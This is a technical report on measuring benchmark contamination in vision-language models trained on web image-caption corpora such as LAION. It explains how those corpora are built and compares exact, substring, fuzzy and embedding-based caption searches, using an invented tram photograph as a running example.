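# Estimating benchmark contamination in vision-language models trained on web image-caption data

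## Image-caption corpora, vision-language models and what contamination means

A vision-language model works with images and text together. Some match an image to the description that fits it best, and others answer questions about an image in ordinary sentences. Both kinds learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from web pages, each paired with a short piece of text from the page. Researchers test the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with a correct label, caption or answer for each. Many benchmark images also come from the web, so a model may already have learned from a test image or its answer during training. Researchers call this contamination or leakage.

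A benchmark is contaminated for a given model when some of its test items, in whole or in part, are in the model's training data. Inflation is the number of points those items add to the model's score. A test item can be in the training data without raising the score, so contamination does not always cause inflation.

This report uses one invented test item as its example from here on. A photographer takes a picture of a yellow tram stuck behind a white van and posts it on the photo-sharing site Flickr under the title "Tuesday, as usual". Some years later, a benchmark's makers select the photograph and pay an annotator to describe it. The annotator writes, "A yellow tram waits behind a white van parked on the rails." A second annotator adds the question "What is blocking the tram?" and the answer "a van".

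### How a corpus like LAION is made

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million image-text pairs, which it did not publish. Most public copies and extensions of CLIP use open collections instead. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the most common are those of LAION, a non-profit research organisation. LAION released LAION-400M in 2021 and the much larger LAION-5B in 2022, and built both using similar methods.

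The raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that adds a snapshot of some three billion pages about once a month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how image-caption pairs are extracted from it. A script searches each page's code for image tags with alt text, a description that a screen reader can read aloud or a browser can show when the image fails to load. Each tag yields an image address and a caption. LAION then downloaded each image from its address and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data.

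Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) removed some duplicates from the earlier corpus, LAION-400M, by looking for repeated web addresses and alt texts. This check does not compare the images themselves, so the same photograph on two websites can remain as two image-caption pairs.

The main filter comes last, and it uses CLIP itself. CLIP turns an image into an embedding $u$ and a text into an embedding $v$, each a list of numbers, and the filter compares the two by cosine similarity:

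$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. LAION-400M kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3, a threshold its creators chose by inspecting samples. LAION-5B used a threshold of 0.28 for English pairs and 0.26 for all others. This filtering removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

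*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this filter, calls the pairs before filtering the "raw dataset" and those that remain the "filtered dataset". An auditor needs this distinction. The tram photograph paired with "Tuesday, as usual" would probably fail the filter, because the text has nothing to do with trams. If a local news site reprinted the photograph with the alt text "tram blocked by parked van", that pair would probably pass. The filter therefore favours copies whose text describes the picture, which are also the copies most likely to give an answer away. It still lets through poor descriptions. Schuhmann and colleagues print LAION-5B captions such as "sun snow dog" and "pink, japan, aesthetic image", and they warn that alt text can be search-engine spam or a loose string of keywords.

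LAION publishes the corpus as a table in which each row has an image's address, alt text, height and width, similarity score and a few automatic tags. The table doesn't include the images, and LAION kept no archive of them and doesn't guarantee that the links still work. Anyone who trains on the corpus therefore has to download the images and gets only those still online. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) tried to download Conceptual Captions, an older set of about 3.3 million web images released in the same way, and got fewer than 2.9 million. Two models "trained on LAION-5B" may have learned from somewhat different images, and an auditor who downloads the corpus today gets a third set. The captions stay complete because they are in the table, which is much of the appeal of searching them. For LAION-400M, LAION also released the CLIP embedding of every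 image, so an auditor can search the embeddings without downloading the images.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. Its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion pairs and is a strict subset of the original (LAION, 2024). A test item missing from Re-LAION-5B may therefore still have been in the corpus that an older model used. In 2023, LAION also computed a hash of each original image, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that downloaders can check whether an address still leads to the same file.

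Some corpora are filtered to remove test images. DataComp CommonPool, a public corpus of 12.8 billion pairs from 2023, draws on the same web archive as LAION-5B and, according to its creators, overlaps substantially with it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that one step in its construction removes images that match evaluation sets. Unless the user turns this off, the download script also blurs faces, so a copy of a test photograph that escaped removal would reach the model with its faces blurred.

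### Contrastive models

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) to tell which caption belongs to which image. They first tried a model that predicted the words of the caption, but abandoned it because it learned too slowly.

The method takes a batch of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 for CLIP. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. That gives $N^2$ possible combinations, of which $N$ are real pairs and $N^2-N$ are wrong. Write $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity of image $j$ and caption $k$, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. Training lowers the loss

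$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{kj}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{jk}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image $k$ fits its own caption better than any other caption in the batch. The second is small when caption $k$ fits its own image better than any other. Training therefore pulls an image towards the text that came with it, whether or not the text describes the image. The caption "tram blocked by parked van" pulls the tram photograph towards text about trams and vans, while "Tuesday, as usual" pulls it towards text about Tuesdays.

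CLIP can classify images without further training. The tester embeds the name of each class, usually inside a short phrase, and picks the class whose embedding is closest to that of the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Retrieval tests work the same way, but with thousands of captions in place of the class names, so they repeat the training task of matching images with captions. A model that saw a test pair during training has already been trained to match that image with that caption.

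Radford and colleagues trained CLIP for 32 passes over the data, so the model trained 32 times on any test image that appeared once in the corpus. Each time, the training code cut a random square out of the image, so a cropped copy from another website differs less than one might expect from the input the model receives from the original.

Radford and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch, so test data could enter CLIP's training only through the image-caption corpus. They also acknowledge that they repeatedly checked scores on full validation sets during development. This can also inflate scores, but it puts no test items into the training data, so it falls outside the definition of contamination used here.

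### Generative models

A generative vision-language model writes text in reply to a picture and a prompt. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes the now-standard recipe, which joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model with a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into input the language model can use. Training begins with large-scale data that pairs images with text, followed by fine-tuning on instructions and questions. Many models then go through further rounds that reward answers people prefer or answers a program can check. Each component and each round of training brings its own data, which may contain benchmark examples.

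Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from late 2025, starts from an encoder called SigLIP 2, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). SigLIP 2, like CLIP, was trained on web images and their text. If the tram photograph was in that training data, Qwen3-VL inherits the exposure, however carefully its developers cleaned their own data.

The language model in a vision-language model is first trained on text alone. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* that this text can contain the questions of an image benchmark. Benchmark makers often post their captions, questions and answers as a file on a code-hosting site. If a crawler picks the file up, the language model can learn an answer, such as that a van is blocking the tram, without seeing the image.

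Image-caption pairs enter training at alignment, the stage that trains the projector. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that LLaVA, an early and much-copied open model, used 595,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions at this stage, with the original caption as the text to predict. Qwen3-VL's developers trained only the projector at this stage, using about 67 billion tokens (word fragments and their image equivalents) of captioned images and similar material. They then trained the whole model, adding visual questions and web documents with pictures in the running text.

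Fine-tuning data look most like a test, because each image comes with a question and an answer. *StableLLaVA* (2023) reports that LLaVA's 158,000 dialogues derive from the images of COCO, a large set of Flickr photographs that is also a standard benchmark, and that its successor LLaVA-1.5 added questions from GQA and other sets to reach 665,000 examples. Training on a benchmark's training split is normal practice and not in itself contamination. But benchmarks change their splits, and datasets reuse each other's images. COCO's 2017 training split includes nearly all of its 2014 validation split, so a model trained on the first should not be tested on the second.

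The same material also circulates in several versions. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into 24 million fine-tuning samples, and found three online variants of AI2D, a set of science diagrams. Their conversion rules put a prompt such as "Describe this image" before a caption and turn annotations of position into yes-or-no questions. A search for the original wording can miss annotations converted this way, which is one reason to compare images too, as Wiedmann and colleagues did against 66 benchmarks.

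Some developers train a single model from scratch on a mixture of images and text, rather than joining a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) calls this native multimodal pre-training. The encoder and language model then have no separate training histories, and the single mixture may contain whole test items, both image and text.

Searching captions for contamination is harder when developers keep the web images but have another model write new captions for them, as some now do. *Mage-VL* (2026) describes about 350 million image-caption pairs in which long machine-written descriptions replace short alt text. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), the encoder learns from the original alt text, while the rest of the model learns from captions that Qwen2.5-VL wrote for the same images. Suppose the tram photograph entered such a corpus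 with alt text that didn't mention the van. The new caption might read, "A yellow tram has stopped because a white delivery van stands on its rails." That caption would contain the answer even though nobody copied a word from the benchmark, and a search of the published alt text would miss it.

### Where benchmarks get their pictures and their words

The images and text in a benchmark often come from different sources. The table lists some common cases, most of them from Ramos and colleagues' catalogue.

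| Benchmark | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | Flickr | five captions per image by annotators, and object labels |
| Flickr30k | Flickr | captions by annotators |
| Conceptual Captions, validation split | web pages | alt text, after cleaning |
| ImageNet, validation split | Flickr | class labels |
| TextCaps | Open Images, an older dataset from Flickr | captions by annotators |
| Country211 | YFCC100M, an older dataset from Flickr | the country of the photograph |
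| ObjectNet | new photographs by crowd workers in their homes | object labels |

Schuhmann and colleagues judge ObjectNet unlikely to be in Common Crawl because its pictures did not come from the web, though they could still end up there later if someone posted them. TextCaps and Country211 carry a less obvious risk, because a training set that includes either one's parent dataset may also include its images under another name.

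The source of a benchmark's captions, shown in the last column, determines what a caption search can find. Conceptual Captions took its text from alt text on web pages, as LAION does, so if both collected the same image from the same page, their captions should be close. They may not be identical, because Conceptual Captions cleaned the text and replaced many names with general terms. Captions written by annotators, however, never appeared on the Flickr pages the images came from. LAION may well contain the tram photograph with the photographer's words or a newspaper's, but a search for the annotator's caption, "A yellow tram waits behind a white van parked on the rails", will miss it. If the search does find that sentence, either someone has republished the benchmark or somebody else wrote the same thing about another tram. Such coincidences are more likely when captions are short and plain.

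### Kinds of contamination

A test item has an image $i$, a question or prompt $x$ and a correct answer $y$. For a captioning benchmark, the prompt is a request for a description and $y$ is the caption. Image-only contamination means that $i$ is in the training data with text that does not give $y$. Pair contamination means that $i$ is in the training data with text that gives $y$, in the benchmark's words or in others. Text-only contamination means that the benchmark's text is in the training data without $i$.

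| What the training data hold | Kind |
|---|---|
| The tram photograph with "Tuesday, as usual" | image-only |
| The photograph with "tram blocked by parked van" | pair |
| The photograph with the annotator's sentence, or with the question and answer | pair |
| The question and answer in a text file, without the picture | text-only |
| The photograph with its Flickr title in one place, the question and answer in another | image-only and text-only, never joined |
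| A photograph of another tram with the annotator's exact sentence | text-only if someone copied the sentence; otherwise coincidence |

The kind of contamination depends on the task as well as the data. Suppose the photograph came with the words "tram in Lisbon". That is pair contamination for a benchmark that asks where a picture was taken, but image-only contamination for the question about the van. Country211 is a real example. CLIP's training data included part of the collection the benchmark came from, but Radford and colleagues found that the text beside the duplicates often did not mention the location.

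The text paired with a test image in the training data can also give the wrong answer. Ramos and colleagues found 789 images in ImageNet's validation split with an identical copy in its training split, and 778 of those copies had a different label. A model that memorised the copies with their labels would be marked wrong on those images.

Song and colleagues define contamination differently. They call it unimodal when $x$, alone or with $y$, is in a language model's text corpus, and cross-modal when $i$ and $x$ are together in the multimodal data, with or without $y$. The tram photograph with its Flickr title does not count under either definition, because the benchmark's question is missing. This is reasonable for a study of fine-tuning data, but for web corpora it leaves out what may be the most common case.

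If the news site used the photographer's file unchanged, the two copies have the same hash. More likely, it shrank, cropped and resaved the picture, which produces a near-duplicate with a different hash. A second photograph of the tram, taken a moment later by a passer-by, is not a copy, however similar it looks, but software that compares embeddings has trouble telling such photographs from near-duplicates. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a medical question-answering benchmark, had an extremely close neighbour in a collection of figures from medical papers. With a different encoder, the share was 4.2%. The researchers then inspected every flagged image and found that the matches were scans of the same type and view from different patients.

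Ramos and colleagues sort leakage by modality, coverage and degree. Modality is image-only if just the image leaked, and full if the benchmark's annotations leaked with it. Coverage is intra-dataset when the training and test splits of one dataset overlap, and inter-dataset when test images from one dataset appear in another. Degree is hard for identical images and soft for nearly identical ones. They count a cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of at least 0.98 as hard, and one of at least 0.95 but below 0.98 as soft. If the news site's cropped tram in LAION fell in the soft range, it would be a soft, inter-dataset leak.

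Its modality is harder to classify. The caption "Tram blocked by parked van" answers the question, so this is pair contamination in the terms used here, but Ramos and colleagues would not count it as full leakage because the caption is not the benchmark's annotation. Their soft category is also wider than near-duplicates. By their own description, it often includes the same person or object in a different pose, which must be a different photograph. Their scheme starts from images, so it does not cover text-only contamination. When they searched LAION, they found up to about a tenth of a benchmark's test images. That count does not separate image-only from pair contamination, because they compared only the images and not the accompanying text.

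## Searching a corpus for a benchmark's captions

An auditor who has a benchmark's captions and a corpus's table of alt texts can search the second for the first. The usual summary of such a search is the caption match rate, the share of test items whose caption has a match in the corpus. For test captions $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a corpus $C$, it is

$$M(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{c\in C}\operatorname{sim}(y_i,c)\ge\tau\right]$$

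Here sim is a similarity score between two texts, from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold the auditor chooses. An exact match scores 1. The bracket equals 1 if the closest caption in the corpus reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The rate depends on the corpus, the text cleaning, the similarity score and the threshold, so a published rate means little unless all four are reported.

### Choosing the corpus

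The best corpus to search is the one the model was trained on, if it is public. For example, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, was trained on LAION-400M, which is public. For a generative model, the search should also cover the fine-tuning data. Some fine-tuning datasets are public too, such as FineVision, which Wiedmann and colleagues merged from existing datasets.

If the developers replaced the alt text with new captions, the auditor should search the new captions. For example, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues published their machine-written captions for 19 million images from Re-LAION-5B (*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, 2025).

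For CLIP and other models with undisclosed training data, the auditor has to search a proxy corpus, a public dataset that stands in for the real one. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) reports such a check of three question-answering benchmarks against LAION-100M, Conceptual Captions and COCO's captions. The researchers first looked for the benchmark images in each corpus, then used GPT-4 to judge whether the caption of a matching image revealed the answer. The highest overlap rates were 84.46% for images alone and 33.13% for images with a revealing caption. These figures measure overlap between public datasets. The developers of a closed model may have trained on all of that material or removed the test images first. Neither a match nor a miss in a proxy proves whether the model saw the item.

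Contamination estimates can differ widely even between corpora from the same source. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a search engine for web text in *Infini-gram mini* and use it to track text benchmarks in successive snapshots of Common Crawl. In their *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, the share of contaminated items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.7% in one 2025 snapshot, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. An auditor who had picked the first snapshot as a proxy would have concluded that GSM8K was almost uncontaminated.

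LAION withdrew the original LAION-5B and now offers two replacements behind a registration form. LAION says its filters removed 1.1% of the pairs for Re-LAION-5B-research and 3.0% for Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, including most sexual images. However, its download page lists about 2.1 billion English pairs in the safe version, compared with 2.32 billion in the original, a drop of about 9%. The safety filters account for only a third of that drop. The research version is better to search because it contains everything in the safe version and more.

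LAION assembled LAION-5B from crawls up to September 2022, and its replacements add nothing newer. If annotators wrote a benchmark's captions after that date, an exact match can't be a leaked copy of the benchmark. LAION also divided the corpus by language into English, other languages, and 1.27 billion pairs whose language its software couldn't identify. Very short English captions can end up in that last part, so a search should include it.

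The caption table also lists pairs that some models were never trained on. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) obtained only 377 million of LAION-400M's images because of missing or broken links. A search of the full table would still count the captions of the roughly 23 million images missing from their training data. If the developers kept a list of the rows they downloaded, the auditor should search only those.

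### Cleaning the text and finding exact matches

Benchmark makers and website owners format text differently, so the auditor has to clean the benchmark captions and the corpus text in the same way. Formatting also varies among COCO's own captions. Among the examples in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), one starts with a lower-case letter and has no full stop, while another ends with two full stops.

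The basic steps are to convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation and reduce repeated spaces to one. Web text also contains leftover markup, such as `&amp;` for an ampersand, which needs decoding. In Unicode, some accented letters, such as "é", can be either a single character or a plain letter followed by a separate accent. The two forms look the same on screen but don't match until a program converts them to one form. Captions left empty after these steps need to be removed, because all empty strings match each other.

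Exact matching then takes a single pass through the corpus. A hash function such as MD5 turns each cleaned caption into a 16-byte code, and identical captions always get the same code. The auditor stores the codes of the test captions, then computes the code of each corpus caption and checks whether it matches a stored one. With 1,000 test captions and 400 million pairs, this takes 400 million quick lookups. Storing the codes of all the corpus captions would take only 6.4 GB, and the auditor could then check any number of benchmarks against them without another pass through the corpus.

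Two different texts can share a hash code, but this is very unlikely. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) repeated their hashing of more than seven billion texts with a different random seed, and no count changed.

When a benchmark has several captions per image, as COCO does with five, an auditor can count either matching captions or images with at least one match. If 2% of captions matched, independently of each other, then $1-0.98^5$, or 9.6%, of images would have a match. If the auditor doesn't report which was counted, readers could misjudge the rate by a factor of almost five.

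Elazar and colleagues used hashes to count duplicates in ten large corpora, including LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Of its 2.32 billion captions, 1.25 billion (54%) exactly match at least one other caption. These form 342 million groups of identical captions, so the corpus has about 1.4 billion distinct captions. "Front Cover" occurs 1,003,863 times and "Wall View 002" 681,753 times. The median caption has 54 characters.

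Web addresses repeat much less often than captions, in about 7% of rows, so most of the repeated captions belong to different addresses. The most common entry in the address column is the word "UNLIKELY", which occurs 33,142 times and is probably the result of a processing error. It doesn't lead to an image. An auditor should therefore save the number of matches for each test caption and the address in every matching row, so that someone can look at the images later.

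In the same study, Elazar and colleagues also searched for 82 benchmarks, but only in four text corpora. They counted an item as contaminated if all its input texts, such as the two sentences of a reasoning problem, occurred in one document. They left out tests with a single input text, arguing that a lone sentence may occur naturally without coming from the benchmark. A caption is usually a lone sentence, so a caption search lacks the safeguard of requiring several texts to occur together.

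Searching a random sample of the corpus saves time but misses most matches. If the sample contains a fraction $f$ of the corpus and a caption occurs $m$ times in the full corpus, the chance of finding it is $1-(1-f)^m$. In a 5% sample, a caption that occurs once has a 5% chance of turning up, and one that occurs twenty times has a 64% chance.

Sampling also makes duplicates look rarer than they are, because a duplicate only shows up if at least two copies land in the sample. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that only 5.82% of the pairs in a sample of LAION-400M shared a caption with another pair, although "Patent Drawing" alone occurred 10,027 times. Differences between LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en may explain part of the gap between 5.82% and 54%, but sampling alone would produce a large gap.

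### Searching for part of a caption

Web pages often add text to a caption, such as a credit or the name of a shop. If a page adds "stock photo" to the annotator's sentence about the tram, exact matching misses it, but a substring search finds it because it looks for the sentence inside longer texts.

The simplest searches of this kind look for names. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) searched all 400 million captions in LAION-400M for the names of actors. They found all 507 well-known actors on their list, and 10 of 18 European actors chosen because they seemed less likely to appear on English-language sites. The method failed on Conceptual Captions, whose makers had replaced names with general words such as "actor", so Hintersdorf and colleagues had to run face recognition on the images instead.

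Reading the whole corpus for every query would be slow, so search engines prepare an index. One kind, the suffix array, treats the corpus as a single long string. It lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the positions where "white van" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches.

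A suffix array takes up about six times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues' engine, Infini-gram mini, uses a more compact structure called an FM-index. The FM-index stores every 32nd entry of the suffix array and a compressed, rearranged copy of the text, and the program works out the missing entries from these as needed. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, but queries take longer.

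Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Such a machine can index up to 700 GB as one piece in 12 to 19 hours. Elazar and colleagues list LAION-2B-en at 570 GB, so indexing it should take less than a day. In Xu and colleagues' tests, counting how often a string of up to ten characters occurs took at most 0.4 seconds. Counting strings of 1,000 characters took 8 to 25 seconds on two of the larger corpora.

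To judge a whole test item, Infini-gram mini cuts it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last. If $S$ is the set of pieces, the overlap score is the share that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[\operatorname{count}(s)>0\right]$$

Xu and colleagues call an item clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80% and suspicious in between. These thresholds work well for a long exam question, which yields dozens of pieces. The tram caption has 59 characters, including the full stop, and yields three pieces, so its score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Without the full stop, it yields two. A caption of fewer than 50 characters yields none, and the formula then divides by zero.

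Other rules from language-model research have the same difficulty. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the rule for GPT-3, which flags a test item if it shares any 13 consecutive words with the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes a ten-word rule for Qwen2.5-Coder and a rule for PaLM, which flags an item if at least 70% of its eight-word sequences occur in the data. The table applies these rules to the tram caption, which has 12 words, and to a COCO caption with eight, "A man jumping a horse over an obstacle."

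| Rule | Pieces in the tram caption | Pieces in the horse caption |
|---|---|---|
| 13 words (GPT-3) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 words (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 3 | 0 |
| 8 words (PaLM) | 5 | 1 |
| 50 characters (Infini-gram mini) | 3 | 0 |

*What's in a Caption?* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) reports that COCO captions average 11.33 tokens, or about 11 words. The GPT-3 rule would therefore classify most of COCO as clean even if the corpus contained every caption word for word.

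Searching for shorter pieces of a caption solves this problem but produces chance matches. Chan and colleagues found that 824 different words make up 90% of the text in COCO's captions, so many short phrases are bound to recur. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect in text benchmarks. They used a language model to compare the dirty items with the documents that contained them, and it classed between 1% and about 3% of the items as false positives, depending on the corpus. These were very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred in an unrelated dialogue. For a short caption, it is safest to search for the whole text and report its length with the result.

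Infini-gram mini is also case-sensitive and matches only exact spellings. An auditor can get around the case sensitivity by cleaning the corpus before indexing it, but matching different spellings requires another method.

### Fuzzy matching

A fuzzy match allows some differences between two texts. The most familiar measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Two COCO annotators, for example, described the same photograph in almost the same words: "a man jumping a horse over an obstacle" and "a person jumping a horse over an object" (shown here in lower case and without full stops).

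Turning "man" into "person" takes five edits, because only the "n" can stay. Turning "obstacle" into "object" also takes five, with "o", "b" and "c" staying in place. The rest is identical, so the edit distance is $d=10$. Ten edits matter more in a short text than in a long one, so the usual score divides by the length of the longer text:

$$r(a,b)=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

The captions have 38 and 39 characters, which gives $r=1-10/39=0.74$. Some software uses a similar name for a different ratio. That ratio is twice the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the combined length of the texts. Here it is $2\times 31/77=0.81$. At a threshold of 0.8, the pair matches under the second ratio but not the first.

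Jaccard similarity compares sets instead of strings. An auditor splits each caption into words or into n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, and divides the number that the two sets share by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The two horse captions share five of nine distinct words, so $J=0.56$. They share four of ten distinct pairs of consecutive words, which gives $J=0.40$. Comparing single words ignores order, so "a man on a horse" and "a horse on a man" count as identical. Longer n-grams avoid this, but a small change in wording then lowers $J$ more.

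Changing a word lowers the similarity most in short texts. Replacing one word in the middle of a caption changes two of its word pairs. If the caption has $k$ distinct pairs and the replacement creates two new ones, the similarity falls to $(k-2)/(k+2)$, which is 0.99 for a page with 500 pairs and 0.69 for the tram caption, which has 11. A caption needs at least 18 pairs, and so 19 words, to stay at 0.8 or above after one replacement. An auditor who uses a threshold of 0.8 from work on web pages will therefore miss most captions in which a single word differs.

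A single word can also be the answer to the test question. The next table compares the tram caption with two texts a corpus might contain.

| Text in the corpus | Edit ratio | Jaccard, words | Jaccard, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow tram waits behind a white car parked on the rails | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| tram blocked by parked van | below 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 |

The first text describes another scene and contains the wrong answer to "What is blocking the tram?". The second contains the right answer and could well be the newspaper's alt text for the test photograph. Yet the first text gets a far higher value on all three scores, because they measure similarity of wording. They are useful for finding edited copies of a caption, but not new descriptions of the same picture.

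Lowering the threshold can raise the match rate but never reduce it. Suppose ten test captions have these edit ratios with their closest captions in the corpus: 1.00, 0.97, 0.91, 0.86, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41.

| Threshold | Caption match rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% |

The corpus is the same in every row. For a real example, *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) compares captions in LAION-2B with writing visible in the images, such as the title on a book cover. It reports that about 15% of the words in captions also appear in the image with exact matching, and 30% with fuzzy matching.

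The match rate also depends on the size of the corpus, because the formula uses the closest caption in the whole corpus and a larger corpus is more likely to contain a close one. A threshold that gives few false matches among three million captions may give many among 400 million. The auditor should therefore take a random sample of matches from the corpus being searched, check them by hand at several thresholds, and report what share are real.

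A search pattern that works well on one corpus can work badly on another. Elazar and colleagues searched their corpora for phone numbers with a single pattern and checked samples of the hits. In C4, a corpus of ordinary web pages, 92% of the sampled hits were phone numbers, compared with only 7% in LAION-2B-en.

### Avoiding a comparison of every pair

Checking 1,000 test captions against each of 400 million captions takes $4\times10^{11}$ comparisons. One processor core would need more than four and a half days at a million comparisons per second, which is a reasonable assumption for short texts. COCO's often-used test set of 5,000 images has 25,000 captions, so searching for all of them would take almost four months.

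Two shortcuts reduce the work without losing any matches. The auditor can first remove duplicate captions, keeping a count for each, which would shrink LAION-2B-en by about 39%. The program can also skip any caption whose length differs too much from the benchmark caption's, because the edit distance is never smaller than the difference in length. At a threshold of 0.8, the tram caption, which has 58 characters after cleaning, can only match captions of 47 to 72 characters.

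MinHash compares short summaries of the captions. A hash function assigns a number to every word pair, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each caption. Two captions have the same smallest number if the word pair that produced it is in both sets. With a good hash function, the probability of a match equals the captions' Jaccard similarity, $J$. The program repeats the step with, say, 128 different functions and estimates $J$ as the share of them that produce a match.

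On its own, this makes each comparison faster but doesn't reduce their number. A second step, locality-sensitive hashing, does. It divides the 128 numbers into $b$ bands of $q$ numbers each and stores captions in a table under each band. Only captions that agree on an entire band go on to a full comparison. The chance that this happens for a pair with similarity $J$ is

$$P=1-(1-J^q)^b$$

With 32 bands of four numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.2 has a 5% chance of reaching the full comparison, and a pair with a similarity of 0.8 is almost certain to reach it. The two horse captions have a 96% chance if the sets consist of single words, but only a 56% chance with word pairs. To find pairs like this one more reliably, an auditor needs more bands or fewer numbers per band, either of which leads to more comparisons. Because the method can miss true matches, a report should give the number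 and size of the bands as well as the threshold.

### Sentence embeddings

To find "tram blocked by parked van", an auditor needs a score that reflects meaning. A sentence-embedding model gives similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so the auditor can score two captions by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Chan and colleagues, for example, used such embeddings to measure how much the captions of a single image or video repeat each other.

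In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They embedded about 260 GB of text in around two days on eight H100 processors, covering all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the base training data. The average caption in a LAION sample has about 60 characters, according to *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), so 400 million captions come to roughly 24 GB. Embedding them at the same rate would take about four and a half hours. Storing each embedding as 768 two-byte numbers would take about 600 GB in total.

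For each test item, Spiesberger and colleagues took candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity to that item. They then used a language model to judge whether each candidate was equivalent to the item, and checked 190 of its judgements by hand. They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. Searches for shared word sequences typically miss many such matches, because programmers can write the same function in very different ways.

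The CodeForces result also depended on how many texts the researchers judged for each problem. They judged the 100 closest, but with only the single closest text, the rate was 28.4%. Similarity scores differed between benchmarks. For MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, the closest texts reached only about 0.4, and none proved to be duplicates on inspection. No single cosine threshold would have suited all the benchmarks, which is why the second step, judging the candidates, is important.

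That second step is harder with captions. Two programming problems are equivalent if they specify the same task, and a judge can see this from the text. An embedding search for the tram caption should bring up the newspaper's "tram blocked by parked van", but also captions of other trams stuck behind other vans. A judge who reads only the words cannot tell which caption belongs to the test photograph.

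## Why caption matches give an upper bound, and when they do not

A caption match is evidence only that the text is in the corpus, because the image paired with it may not be the test image. The match rate still gives an upper bound on the share of complete test pairs in the corpus, since a pair can't be there without its caption. This bound holds only under certain conditions, and it doesn't cover every kind of contamination.

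### The bound

A verbatim pair is a test image that comes with the test caption itself. It is the only kind of contamination that requires both the image and the test caption to be in the corpus. For a given benchmark, let

- $V$ be the share of test items with a verbatim pair in the corpus,
- $P$ be the share with pair contamination, verbatim or not,
- $E$ be the share whose image is in the corpus with any text at all (image exposure, for short), and
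- $M$ be the caption match rate for exact matches.

Every item with a verbatim pair also has an exact caption match. It also counts towards pair contamination, and every item with pair contamination counts towards image exposure. Therefore

$$V\le M\qquad\text{and}\qquad V\le P\le E$$

If 2% of a benchmark's captions have an exact match in the training corpus, at most 2% of its items can be in the corpus as verbatim image-caption pairs. An auditor can establish this bound without looking at the images.

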